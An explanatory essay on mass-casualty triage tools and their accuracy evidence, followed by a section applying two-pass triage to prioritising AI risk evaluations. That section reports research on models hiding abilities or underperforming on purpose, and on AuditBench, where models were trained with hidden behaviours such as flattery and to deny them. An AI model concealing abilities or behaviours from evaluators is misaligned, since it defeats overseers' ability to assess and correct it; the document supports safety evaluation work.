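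Suppose a man is sitting with a stab wound in his back. He is talking, taking 20 breaths a minute, with a pulse of 90 and no heavy external bleeding. START, SALT and MITT would all put him in the delayed category, because his body is still compensating for any internal bleeding. Ten Second Triage would make him priority 1. A woman with a broken leg and a pulse of 110 from pain would be priority 1 under MITT and priority 2 under Ten Second Triage. The results differ because Ten Second Triage gives more weight to the type of injury, while the other tools give more weight to vital signs.

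### Sacco's points

The Sacco Triage Method uses a score instead of a flow diagram. The responder grades each casualty's breathing rate, pulse rate and movement in response to commands. Proprietary software then uses the scores and the available resources to set the order of transport. This addresses a weakness of the other protocols, which can put 20 people in the immediate category without indicating who should go first.

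Based on simulations, Sacco's creators expected more people to survive with their method than with START, although Sacco took 45 seconds per patient, compared with 30 for START. Lerner and colleagues note that the same panel of experts helped develop and test the method.

### Treatment before the sort is finished

All of these protocols let responders treat some people before everyone has a tag, because a person can bleed to death or suffocate in the time it takes to sort a crowd. They all include opening the airway. Sacco adds stopping heavy bleeding and releasing air trapped in the chest. SALT has the longest list, which also includes two rescue breaths for children and antidote injectors for chemical attacks. SALT responders give a treatment only if it is quick and the equipment is at hand.

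Under the British tools, responders treat severe bleeding with pressure, a tourniquet or packing, and place unresponsive people in the recovery position. MITT also suggests five rescue breaths for children under 12 who have stopped breathing after submersion or smoke inhalation, if resources allow. Ten Second Triage delays resuscitation until there are responders to spare, and chest seals until sorting is finished.

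These treatments can take much longer than the sorting. Packing a wound in the groin takes at least three minutes of pressure, and a responder who cannot find a capable bystander to take over may have to stay. The ten seconds in the tool's name don't include this time. On the other hand, treating during the sort makes some sorting errors less harmful, because a woman with a tourniquet on her leg has already had the treatment she needed most urgently, whatever colour her band is.

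### Tests on hospital registries

Most large accuracy studies use trauma registries, whose patients were mostly injured one at a time, in falls, car crashes and fights. Researchers use each patient's recorded readings to work out how a protocol would have tagged them, then check whether the patient needed urgent treatment.

Xu and colleagues did this for 57,979 adults in England and Wales. They counted patients who met the priority 1 criteria as serious cases. The table shows some existing tools and the two they built with machine learning. Its last column is calculated from the published rates, which imply that about 96 of every 1,000 patients were serious cases.

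| Tool | Sensitivity | Overtriage | Ranked urgent per 1,000 patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BCD Triage Sieve (UK military) | 68.2% | 80.8% | 341 |
| Modified START | 54.9% | 66.5% | 158 |
| MPTT-24 (basis of MITT) | 48.4% | 86.7% | 350 |
| NARU Triage Sieve (older UK ambulance tool) | 43.0% | 71.8% | 147 |
| CareFlight | 39.9% | 56.4% | 88 |
| New primary tool | 73.0% | 77.0% | 306 |
| New secondary tool | 77.9% | 76.4% | 318 |

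The military tool found more of the serious cases than any other existing tool, but it did so by ranking a third of all patients as urgent. CareFlight ranked only 88 in every 1,000 patients as urgent. It was right about 38 of them and missed 58 other serious cases. The better choice depends on how many urgent patients the hospitals can take. Rules for choosing a single patient's hospital involve the same trade-off.

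The MPTT-24 performed worse than the military tool, ranking slightly more people as urgent but finding fewer of the serious cases. This matters for MITT, which uses the MPTT-24's thresholds. In *Major incident triage tools*, a letter to hospital chiefs, NHS England justified MITT partly on the grounds that it was more sensitive than other tools.

There is evidence for that claim, but it comes from a comparison with a weaker tool. Vassallo, Smith and Wallis (2017), in *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*, found that the MPTT-24 identified 53.5% of civilians who needed life-saving treatment, while the UK Military Sieve of the time identified 28.0%. To make triage faster, they had raised the tool's upper limit on breathing rate to 24, which lets a responder count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four, but sensitivity fell from 57.8% to 53.5%.

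Xu and colleagues' primary tool looks better than the best existing one on both measures, and it uses only three questions: whether the person is breathing, whether they can obey commands, and whether they have a chest injury. The result deserves some caution because the registry did not record who was breathing at the scene, so the researchers counted anyone who had received an advanced airway intervention there as not breathing. Such an intervention also made the patient priority 1 by definition, so the answer to the first question was partly built into the outcome.

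The information about chest injuries came from hospital records, including scans and operations, which no paramedic will have, so a responder judging chest injuries at the roadside would presumably make more mistakes. The researchers also could not test the primary tool on a second set of patients, because their military registry was missing too many of the readings the tool uses.

The secondary tool's sensitivity rose to 97.6% when it was tested on 5,956 military patients, most of whom had been shot or caught in explosions. The existing military tool also did better on these patients, with a sensitivity of 80.2% among those with enough data, so a good part of the improvement probably came from the change in patients.

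The UK's earlier secondary tool, Triage Sort, had a much worse record. It adds up points for breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, and a person with normal readings gets the full 12 points and the lowest priority. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it identified only 15.7% of the patients who needed life-saving intervention. It was meant to be a more careful second look and took longer to apply than the first sort, so extra time and equipment did not guarantee a better result. NHS England has withdrawn Triage Sort. Health staff now repeat MITT and rely on senior clinicians, an untested stopgap.

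### Who is in the registries

Registry patients differ from bombing victims in both age and injuries. In Xu and colleagues' test group, the median age was 71, and 63% of the patients had fallen from a height of less than 2 metres. Of the 57,979 patients, 91 had been shot and 50 injured in a blast. Older people also react differently to injury, and existing tools were 6 to 15 percentage points less sensitive for people over 65 than for younger adults. A tool might well do better at a concert bombing than it did on registry patients.

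The registry also excludes people who died before reaching hospital. It includes only patients who stayed in hospital more than three days, needed intensive care or died there, so most people with cuts and bruises never enter it. Vassallo and colleagues, who used the same registry, therefore assumed that none of their patients could walk. The assumption is sensible, but it meant they could not test the walking question, which sorts more people at a real scene than any other.

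The readings are also often taken too late. Vassallo and colleagues used the first readings taken in hospital because only 37% of their civilian patients and 17% of their military ones had complete readings from before arrival. By then an ambulance crew may have given fluids or oxygen. Where both sets of readings existed, the typical values were almost identical, which is reassuring about the average patient but less so about a patient who was getting worse.

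Results for the same tool can differ widely between studies. In an Australian study of 1,144 trauma patients, which Lerner and colleagues review, CareFlight had a sensitivity of 82% and START had 85%. The CareFlight figure is twice the one that Xu and colleagues found. The two studies used different patients and different definitions of a serious case, so neither figure is a fixed property of CareFlight.

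### START at a real train crash

On 23 April 2002, a freight train hit a commuter train carrying 262 people in Orange County, California, and paramedics sorted the victims with START. In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) reviewed the hospital records of 148 victims. They counted patients as immediate if they had needed treatment such as a blood transfusion, help with breathing or a major operation within six hours.

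| | Truly immediate | Truly delayed | Truly minor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagged immediate | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Tagged delayed | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Tagged minor | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

The paramedics identified both critically injured patients, which gives START a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.8% to 100%. A protocol that identifies half of all critical patients would get two out of two a quarter of the time, and one that identifies only 16% would do so about one time in 40. The crash is therefore very weak evidence about how often START undertriages critical patients.

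There is more evidence about overtriage, because 20 of the 22 people with an immediate tag did not need one. The paramedics put only 66 of the 148 patients (45%) in the right category, and they ranked 79 of the other 82 too high. Of the three people they ranked too low, one had a chipped vertebra, one had a spinal cord injury, and one had a concussion with a broken rib. All three stayed in hospital for more than a day, but none needed intensive treatment.

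Some of these errors clearly did not come from START itself. Seven patients had tags of delayed or immediate although their records described them as walking at the scene. Other patients were lying on backboards, which ambulance crews use to protect the spine, and paramedics seem to have counted them as unable to walk. Kahn and colleagues could not work out how many of the remaining errors came from the protocol and how many from its users.

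The sorting did affect who travelled first. People tagged immediate reached hospital a median of 1.3 hours after the crash, about an hour before everyone else. People tagged delayed arrived no sooner than those tagged minor, possibly because most of the minor casualties left together on two buses. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because a county-wide disaster drill was about to start less than two miles away and crews had already gathered, ready to do triage.

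Kahn and colleagues had set a target of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for each category, and no category reached both. Bazyar and colleagues' review reports those targets as the study's findings, which makes START look much more accurate than the crash data support.

Data from other real incidents are scarce. Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, found 32 studies of START, nearly all of them simulations. One exception applied three protocols to the records of 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings. All three put exactly 50% of the critically injured in their top category and 75% in their top two. Such exact agreement is unlikely unless very few of the victims were critically injured.

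### The 2026 field test

Registry studies cannot show how quickly people sort a crowd or how soon the bleeding stops. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a simulated attack. Several of the researchers had helped to design the tool. The 37 casualties were 33 actors and four manikins. Eleven needed a total of 14 urgent treatments, such as applying a tourniquet or opening an airway.

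The 55 participants came from the ambulance, police and fire services. In most runs, ten responders and a team leader entered the scene together, and everyone sorted and treated at the same time. An ambulance team went first, using only MITT after 15 minutes of training. All participants then had 30 minutes of training in Ten Second Triage. In the last two runs, a mixed group of 20 used Ten Second Triage and an ambulance team followed with MITT, to imitate primary and secondary triage.

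| Run | Responders | Tool | Seconds to sort everyone | Seconds to last urgent treatment | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Ambulance A | MITT | 1,500 | 1,377 | 73% |
| 2 | Ambulance B | Ten Second | 360 | 340 | 89% |
| 3 | Police A | Ten Second | 420 | 320 | 78% |
| 4 | Fire | Ten Second | 360 | 416 | 70% |
| 5 | Police B | Ten Second | 300 | 185 | 73% |
| 6 | Ambulance A | Ten Second | 480 | 409 | 86% |
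| 7, first pass | 20 from all services | Ten Second | 300 | 233 | 89% |
| 7, second pass | Ambulance A | MITT | 900 | | 81% |
| 8, first pass | 20 from all services | Ten Second | 420 | 158 | 76% |
| 8, second pass | Ambulance B | MITT | 1,020 | | 84% |

Ten Second Triage took an average of 377 seconds, or 10 seconds per casualty, against 40 for MITT alone. These figures are the elapsed time divided by the number of casualties, not the time one responder needs for each person. In runs 2 to 6, ten people worked for an average of 384 seconds on 37 casualties, which is about 104 seconds of work per casualty, including treatment and walking. The same calculation gives about 405 seconds for MITT alone, so the ratio is still nearly four to one, but a lone police officer would be unlikely to triage 37 people in six minutes.

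The time to the last urgent treatment is probably the most important result, because the treatments are what save lives in the first few minutes. Park and colleagues report a mean of 491 seconds with Ten Second Triage and 1,377 with MITT. The first number seems to be an arithmetic slip that makes the new tool look slower than it was. The seven Ten Second Triage runs average 294 seconds, and adding the MITT run to their total but still dividing by seven gives 491.

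Practice can't explain the difference, because runs 2 to 5 were each a different team's first attempt, and all four teams gave the last treatment within 416 seconds. Some teams did see the same 37 injuries more than once, although the researchers moved the casualties around between runs. Only one run used MITT alone, so nobody knows how much another team's time would have differed, but it would have to differ a great deal to close the gap.

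Accuracy was about the same, at 80.3% for Ten Second Triage and 79.3% for MITT. Responders ranked 6.2% of casualties too low with Ten Second Triage and 5.4% with MITT. These are shares of all casualties, not of the serious ones, so they are a poor guide to how many priority 1 patients either tool missed. The MITT average also includes the two second passes. Responders who used MITT without a first pass were right 73% of the time and never tagged three of the 37 casualties.

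### Does a fast first pass speed up a slow second one?

Park and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that MITT took 1,500 seconds by itself but an average of 960 after Ten Second Triage, a saving of 36%. If this effect is real, it is good news for anyone who has to sort in two stages, because the quick first sort would make up for part of the time it takes by speeding up the second. Unfortunately, the experiment can't rule out several more ordinary explanations.

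The comparison relies on one control run, which took 56% longer than the average second pass. Teams of the same size using Ten Second Triage took from 300 to 480 seconds, so the slowest took 60% longer than the fastest. Differences between teams or between attempts could produce a gap like that even if the first pass did not speed up the second.

Practice is also a much better explanation here than it was for the treatment times. Before the control run, the ambulance team had 15 minutes' training and had never seen the casualties. When it made the second pass in run 7, it had already sorted them with MITT in run 1 and Ten Second Triage in run 6. It took 900 seconds instead of 1,500, and it would probably have improved somewhat even if nobody had gone in ahead of it.

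The two tasks also differed. In the control run, the team had to stop and give 14 treatments. By the time of the second passes, the first responders had already given them. This is a benefit of a quick first pass, but it moves the treatment work to that pass and does not make the careful sorting faster.

The first passes in runs 7 and 8 each had 20 responders, twice as many as the control run. The two passes together took 1,200 seconds in run 7 and 1,440 in run 8, against 1,500 for MITT alone in the control run. But if ten people made each second pass, the two-stage sort saved time without saving labour, since run 7 used about 4.2 hours of responders' work and run 8 about 5.2, compared with 4.2 for the control run.

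A fairer test would randomly assign new teams to make a MITT pass with or without an earlier quick sort, and give the treatments beforehand in both cases. Until someone runs that test, the 36% is best treated as tentative. The case for a quick first pass depends on the earlier treatments, which have considerably stronger evidence behind them.

### Validated against what

Researchers often call a triage tool "validated", but the word can mean very different things. In an exercise, the designers usually decide in advance which category each casualty belongs in, so a high score shows that people can follow the protocol. It doesn't show that the protocol identifies the people who need help.

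START's measured accuracy can vary widely from one test to another. Wisnesky and colleagues describe a trial in which people with no professional training learned START at the last minute and correctly sorted 94% of casualties on paper. Trained paramedics at the California train crash sorted 45% correctly, judged by what happened to the patients. Bazyar and colleagues cite a pooled accuracy of 73% for START, but the tests behind it differed so much, with results from 27% to 99%, that the average is hard to apply to any particular disaster.

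In registry studies too, the choice of standard can make a tool look better than it is. Tiyawat and colleagues put SALT's sensitivity for immediate patients at 94.9% when tested against Triage Sort, but at 68.6% against a standard based on the care patients needed. Triage Sort had missed most of the people needing life-saving treatment in the British data, so agreement with it is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy. Switching from Triage Sort to the care-based standard also raised SALT's sensitivity for delayed patients from 1.3% to 72.2%, even though the patients and their tags were the same.

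In a small Iranian study, *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* (Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues, 2023), two nurses used SALT to sort 100 simulated patients and got 62% and 55% right. The researchers then added definitions of minor and fatal injuries to the protocol, and both nurses scored 92% when they sorted the same patients again. The second test was circular, because the added definitions came from the reference standard used to mark the nurses' answers.

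Giving the nurses some of the answers did little for the most urgent patients, although such help usually improves scores. Overall accuracy was 92%, but each nurse still ranked eight of the 13 patients who belonged in the immediate category too low, an undertriage rate of 62%.

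## Ranking AI risks in two passes

AI evaluators could borrow the two passes of mass-casualty triage by quickly screening every risk and then fully evaluating a few. Disaster responders use triage to ration treatment, however, while AI evaluators would use it to ration diagnosis. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon protects nobody until a lab acts on the result. The procedure below is inferred from medicine, and nobody has tested it on AI.

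### Tests that could change a decision

If the capacity to diagnose risks is scarce, a full evaluation is worth its evaluator-days only if the result could change what someone does. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to establish which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it. In their example, an official deciding whether to allow a model's release worries that software developers could use it to attack the critical infrastructure they work for. These attackers already know their target, so there is little point in testing whether the model can research a target from outside. If the official's jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, evaluators can also skip the nuclear scenarios.

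In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before acting. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model carries a serious risk. The harm would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that prevents it costs 5. Without a test, the lab should add the safeguard, because the expected harm of 25 units is greater than the safeguard's cost. A perfect test would let the lab skip the safeguard three times out of four, which reduces the average cost from 5 units to 1.25. The test is therefore worth up to 3.75 units.

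An imperfect test may be worth nothing. Suppose a test flags 75% of serious risks and 25% of the others. If it doesn't flag this risk, the chance that the risk is serious falls from 25% to 10%. The expected harm is then 10 units, which is still more than the safeguard costs, so the lab should add the safeguard whatever the result. If the safeguard cost 15 units instead, the lab could skip it when the test didn't flag the risk, and the same test would be worth about 3 units.

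The need for testing therefore rises with the cost of the safeguard. A screen that is too weak to show whether a lab needs a safeguard can still be useful, because its main purpose is to help allocate evaluator-days.

### Where else the comparison fails

Evaluators can only rank the risks they have listed, and they can't count the ways a model might cause harm as a paramedic counts casualties. Gekker and colleagues say that defining every threat in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend starting with a list and refining it while building the tests. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

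AI risks also overlap more than injuries do. Medics learn little about one casualty's breathing from another's broken leg, but a model that becomes much better at programming may become more dangerous in cyberattacks, AI research and sabotage. After one surprising result, evaluators should therefore reconsider how they ranked related risks.

The most helpful difference is that evaluators can reuse a test. A surgeon has to do each operation from the beginning, whereas a test of hacking ability may take weeks to build but only hours to run on the next model. This is a reason to build screens even when the first one seems to take too much work. But tests become less reliable over time. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may reproduce a solution from memory if the task was in its training data, in which case the test no longer measures what its designers intended.

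### The procedure

1. List every risk anyone can identify, including those for which no test exists.
2. Where harm would be fast and a protection is cheap, add the protection at once.
3. Screen every risk on the list.
4. Rank each risk as test now, test later, watch, or no test needed.
5. Run full evaluations in order, starting at the top of the test-now group.
6. Hold some evaluator-days back for risks that later evidence moves up.

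The first step leaves out OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, because evaluators who drop the risks they can't test for will have no record of which tests they need to build. The list should also show why each low-ranked risk is low, with severity and probability scores so that outsiders can check the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks, partly because the company had not published these scores for the risks it had ranked low.

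Evaluators screen every risk, even one that looks harmless, for the same reason that a SALT responder eventually assesses the people who walked away. The screen has to take little enough effort for this to be realistic.

| Rank | When to use it | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test now | The harm could be severe, the screen cannot rule it out, and the result could change a decision before release | Who will test it, and by when |
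| Test later | The same concerns apply, but protections or a limited release make waiting tolerable | A date for the test |
| Watch | The screen shows no sign of the ability, or nobody can yet build a useful test | The evidence that would move it up |
| No test needed | The harm would be small and easy to put right, or the lab will protect against it whatever the result | The reason |

A risk can be severe and still belong under "no test needed". A lab that has already decided to block all help with nerve agents may learn little from testing whether the model could give that help, although it should still test whether the block works. A severe risk that lacks a test belongs under "test now" if evaluators could build one in time, and under "watch" if they could not.

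The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, also sorts risks into four groups, by urgency and potential consequences. Urgent but localised harms call for a rapid response, slow but widespread ones for long-term monitoring, and those that are neither urgent nor widespread for routine management. Only the fourth group, where harm would be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, gets pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities. This supports saving full evaluations for a minority of risks, though the report sets no numerical thresholds and presents no evidence that its sorting works.

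Within the test-now group, the order should depend on how much evaluators expect to learn per evaluator-day. Suppose two risks would do equal harm. One has a 50% chance of being serious and needs 30 evaluator-days, and the other has a 30% chance and needs 10. Evaluators should begin with the second, because they would expect to find 0.03 serious risks per evaluator-day instead of 0.017. An exception is any test on which other results depend. If a model may be hiding its abilities, evaluators should investigate that first, since it affects how far they can trust the other results.

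### Protecting before the testing is conclusive

In the 2026 field test of Ten Second Triage, the best evidence for a quick first pass was that urgent treatments happened sooner. The closest equivalent for AI is a safeguard that a lab adds before it knows whether the model needs it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that developers can take quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, if those measures can reduce it to a low level. He would save elaborate commitments, in which a test result triggers a safeguard, for protections that are costly or take a long time to prepare.

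Anthropic did something similar in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help. But the model knew more about the subject than earlier ones, and the company could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for every previous model. So it applied the stronger protections and called the step precautionary and provisional.

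The protections included software that checks conversations for help with such weapons and blocks it. They also included stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anthropic expected the model to refuse legitimate requests on only a narrow range of topics. Anthropic continued testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

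In value-of-information terms, Anthropic had decided that a firm answer was not worth the delay. More tests might have shown that the protections were unnecessary, but meanwhile the company would have had to hold the model back or release it with weaker protections. However, the protections were easy to apply at that point only because Anthropic had been developing them for months. A lab that starts building safeguards after its first worrying result won't have this option.

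The case also shows why a safeguard can't always replace a test. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that users could get around commercial models' refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and that nobody knew when developers would solve the problem. An early safeguard may justify moving a risk from "test now" to "test later", but a severe risk should stay on the list until someone has tested the safeguard.

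### What to ask about each risk

The screen could consist of six questions, which a small team might answer in a few hours with the help of some automated tests.

| Question | What evaluators can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| How severe would the harm be? | Damage from similar events in the past | Damage from an event without precedent |
| Could anyone reverse it? | Whether the lab can withdraw the model, or has published its weights | Whether society could repair the harm |
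| How fast would it happen? | How quickly past incidents spread | How long defenders would have to respond |
| How exposed are people? | Numbers of users, and the tools and systems the model can reach | How many people would try to misuse it |
| Are there signs of the ability? | Scores on cheap tests, and incidents with similar models | What the model could do with better elicitation, or if it is underperforming on purpose |
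| How easy is protection? | The cost of a safeguard, and how often it blocks legitimate work | Whether a determined attacker could get past it |

Severity matters most, but evaluators can observe less about it than about exposure or the cost of protection. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion of damage or a "nontrivial" chance of doing more than $100 billion, and accepted that such estimates always involve judgement. Severity also depends on how people respond. If criminals used a new model for large-scale fraud, banks might improve their defences after the first cases and prevent most of the potential loss.

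Evaluators may give the observable answers too much weight because they have numbers for them. The World Internet Conference cites a database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, with about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The conference's report cautions that these totals depend partly on what journalists cover and how the database collects its records. Because such records often include fraud and fake videos but cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened, a screen based mainly on past incidents would put loss of control near the bottom of every list.

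One remedy is to record whether each answer is an observation or a guess, and not to lower the ranking of a potentially catastrophic risk based on a guess alone. Inexperienced SALT responders may likewise choose the immediate category when they are unsure. The remedy will produce some false alarms, but a more experienced evaluator could correct many of them before the full evaluations begin.

It is less clear how to combine the six answers. If evaluators add up points, several reassuring answers can outweigh an alarming one, and the points-based Triage Sort performed badly. But if one alarming answer is enough to flag a risk, false alarms become common. If each question wrongly flagged 10% of minor risks, and the errors were independent, six questions would flag 47% of them. A reasonable compromise is to flag a risk when the harm could be severe and evaluators have either some sign that the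 model has the ability or no good evidence that it lacks it.

### Cheap tests of ability

A good screen for ability tests for something the model would need to cause the harm. Karnofsky suggests first describing the hardest test that evaluators could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Evaluators can then design tests of the prerequisites that are easier to run. A model that fails one of these probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may lack it too. Such a screen should have high sensitivity and lower specificity, which suits a first pass. It becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually every new model passes.

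Researchers have recently found several ways to make automated tests cheaper to run. One is to adapt the questions to the model, as many computerised exams do for people. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the past answers of more than 3,000 models to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Their software updates its estimate of a new model's ability after each answer, picks the next question from the five most informative, and stops when the estimate is precise enough.

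In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used a simpler rule, keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. The savings matter because running one agent on the study's main set of benchmarks (standard collections of tasks) cost a median of roughly $800 in fees, and a single run of one benchmark cost as much as $2,829.

A third approach predicts the result of the expensive test instead of running it. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) selected 100 cheap questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and used the answers to predict how well a model would do as an agent, for instance at fixing bugs in real software. They checked the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others.

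Evaluators can also keep all the questions but repeat them fewer times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that tracks the uncertainty in a model's score during a test. By default, it stops when there is a 97% probability that the true score lies within a range the evaluator chooses (5 percentage points wide in the main experiment).

| Method | Saving | Accuracy | Tested on |
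|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions | Up to 90% of questions; in one case 41 replaced 5,600 | Average error of 0.157 in that case, on an ability scale from about −3 to 3 | Five benchmarks |
| Medium-difficulty tasks | 44–70% of tasks | Rank correlation with full results of 0.90 or more for the best selections | Eight agent benchmarks |
| Cheap substitute questions | Over 99% of the cost | Average error of 3.8 points; 84% of pairs of models in the right order | 14 models, four agent benchmarks |
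| Early stopping | 57–97% of trials | Average change of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Nine settings |

Two other methods also aim to reduce the resources needed to evaluate agents. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task and predicts the outcome from what the agent has done so far. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) distinguishes between choosing tasks to estimate an agent's overall success rate and choosing them to expose failures early. Having a language model judge which tasks were difficult worked best for exposing failures early. Safety evaluators' aim is usually closer to this one, because a single alarming result may matter more than an accurate average.

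### Why a good shortcut may be a poor screen

These savings are impressive, but the researchers were mostly comparing models or estimating average scores. A safety screen has to detect when a model crosses a dangerous level, and several of the shortcuts are weaker at that.

First, a model's rank is little help in judging whether it is dangerous. Ndzomga found that shortened tests still ranked agents almost correctly when the agents used unfamiliar software around the model, but predicted their actual scores much less accurately. The best method explained 90% of the variation in scores under familiar conditions, 65% with unfamiliar software, and 54% when a random fifth of the agents was held back. If every new model is more capable than the last, a screen could rank them all correctly and still miss the one that crosses the threshold. Even with an average error of 3.8 points, as in Song and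 colleagues' work, a screen needs to flag models that score somewhat below the dangerous level, as Google's alert thresholds do.

The shortcuts also tend to drop the hardest tasks. A pass-or-fail task gives information about a model's ability roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model passes. This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for one it passes 1% of the time, so an efficient test avoids very hard tasks. Li and colleagues discard questions on which models' answers hardly vary, including any that every model gets wrong. For a safety evaluator, a task that no model has ever solved may be the most important to keep, because the first success would be a warning.

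Rare successes cause a similar problem for early stopping. If a model completes a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, ten attempts have only a 10% chance of revealing it, and evaluators would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Pilditch therefore made the software five times as cautious when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%. The main experiment did not use this feature because even its weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch checked the feature separately.

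Evaluators of dangerous abilities also rarely have results from thousands of earlier models to calibrate a shortcut with. Song and colleagues needed only 14 models, but they warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those in the calibration set. That is a serious limitation for a safety screen, because the models that differ most from earlier ones most need screening. Early stopping doesn't depend on past models, so it is probably the easiest of the four to use for safety tests now.

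These methods mainly reduce computing costs and waiting time. They help an evaluator who has three days before a release, but the evaluator still has to find a biologist to judge whether a model's protocol would work.

None of the four methods predicts what an unreleased model will be able to do. Ndzomga came closest by using agents already on a public leaderboard to predict the results of agents submitted later. The rank correlation was 0.90, but the best method explained only 71% of the variation in scores. A team could use such predictions to decide which tests to prepare for the next model, but they are too uncertain to justify moving a severe risk into the "no test needed" category.

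### Automated auditing

Benchmarks measure abilities that someone has already thought of. To look for unexpected behaviour, evaluators can have one AI system question another. Petri, an open-source tool released by Anthropic, holds long conversations with a model, simulates users and software tools, and then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. A researcher can test an idea about the model with only minutes of hands-on work. According to its announcement, Anthropic has since passed the development of Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs and combined Petri with Bloom, a tool that examines particular behaviours in more depth. Together, the two tools are already quite close to a two-pass system.

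*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured the sensitivity of automated auditing directly, which is rare for an AI screen. The researchers trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and ten guesses about each model. Because they had planted the behaviours, they had a reference standard that other evaluators lack.

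The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Adding summaries from Petri lowered the rate to 30.9%, while the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised it to 58.0%. That tool succeeded in over 80% of attempts when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it, but it helped much less with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

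These figures probably don't carry over exactly to newer tools and models. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it used Petri's first version with standard scenarios that mostly involved high-stakes sabotage. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model with nothing to find. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat a clean automated audit as proof that a model is safe.

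The tools also missed different things. The investigator recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's summaries and 17 without them, but it recognised a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 attempts with Petri and 60 without it. Running two different quick screens and following up anything either one finds may therefore be better than running one screen twice.

### An example with 100 evaluator-days

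Suppose a team has 100 evaluator-days and a list of 12 risks, three of which are serious. The team doesn't know how many are serious, or which ones. A screen takes half an evaluator-day per risk, and a full evaluation takes 15. These numbers are illustrative.

| Use | Evaluator-days |
|---|---:|
| 12 screens | 6 |
| 5 full evaluations | 75 |
| Reserve | 10 |
| Audits of low-ranked risks | 9 |
| Total | 100 |

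The screen flags 75% of serious risks and 25% of the others. On average, it flags 2.25 of the three serious risks and 2.25 of the nine others. The total of 4.5 is just within the team's capacity for full evaluations. A flagged risk has a 50% chance of being serious, compared with 10% for an unflagged one.

Without a screen, the team could choose six risks at random, spend 90 days on full evaluations and keep the same reserve. It would find 1.5 serious risks on average. The screen lets the team find 50% more serious risks with one fewer full evaluation, and leaves 9 days for audits.

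About a quarter of the time, the screen will flag more than five risks, and the team will have to test some of them later. At other times it will flag fewer than five, and the team can use the spare places for risks that the screen passed. If the team chooses at random in both cases, it will reach an average of 2.2 serious risks, so the simpler figure of 2.25 is close.

A poor screen could remove this advantage. If it detected only 35.5% of serious risks, the investigator's rate with ordinary conversation in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, and still flagged 25% of the others, the team would reach about 1.4 serious risks on average, slightly fewer than by choosing six at random. At 58%, the best tool's rate, the team would reach about 1.9. Under these assumptions, screening is worthwhile only if the screen detects at least about 38% of serious risks.

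The budget also assumes that the screens already exist. If each one took four days to build, the team would spend 48 more days on the first model and have time for only one full evaluation, which would find a serious risk about half the time. If the same screens still worked on later models, the team would again find an average of 2.2 serious risks on the second model, and by the third its total would exceed that of a team choosing at random.

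Even the more accurate screen has a 58% chance of missing at least one of the three serious risks, and the team usually won't know when it does.

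## The cost of ranking too many risks as urgent

An evaluator who is worried about missing serious risks can flag more risks as urgent. American trauma centres do something similar in ordinary times. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, notes that they accept overtriage of about 50% to avoid dangerous undertriage. If a cyclist with only bruises gets a full trauma team, the hospital wastes some money, but the team will usually be free again before anyone else needs it. After a bombing, other patients may need the team before it is free. Trauma surgeons have argued since the 1980s about whether overtriage in such events leads to more deaths.

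### A line through ten bombings

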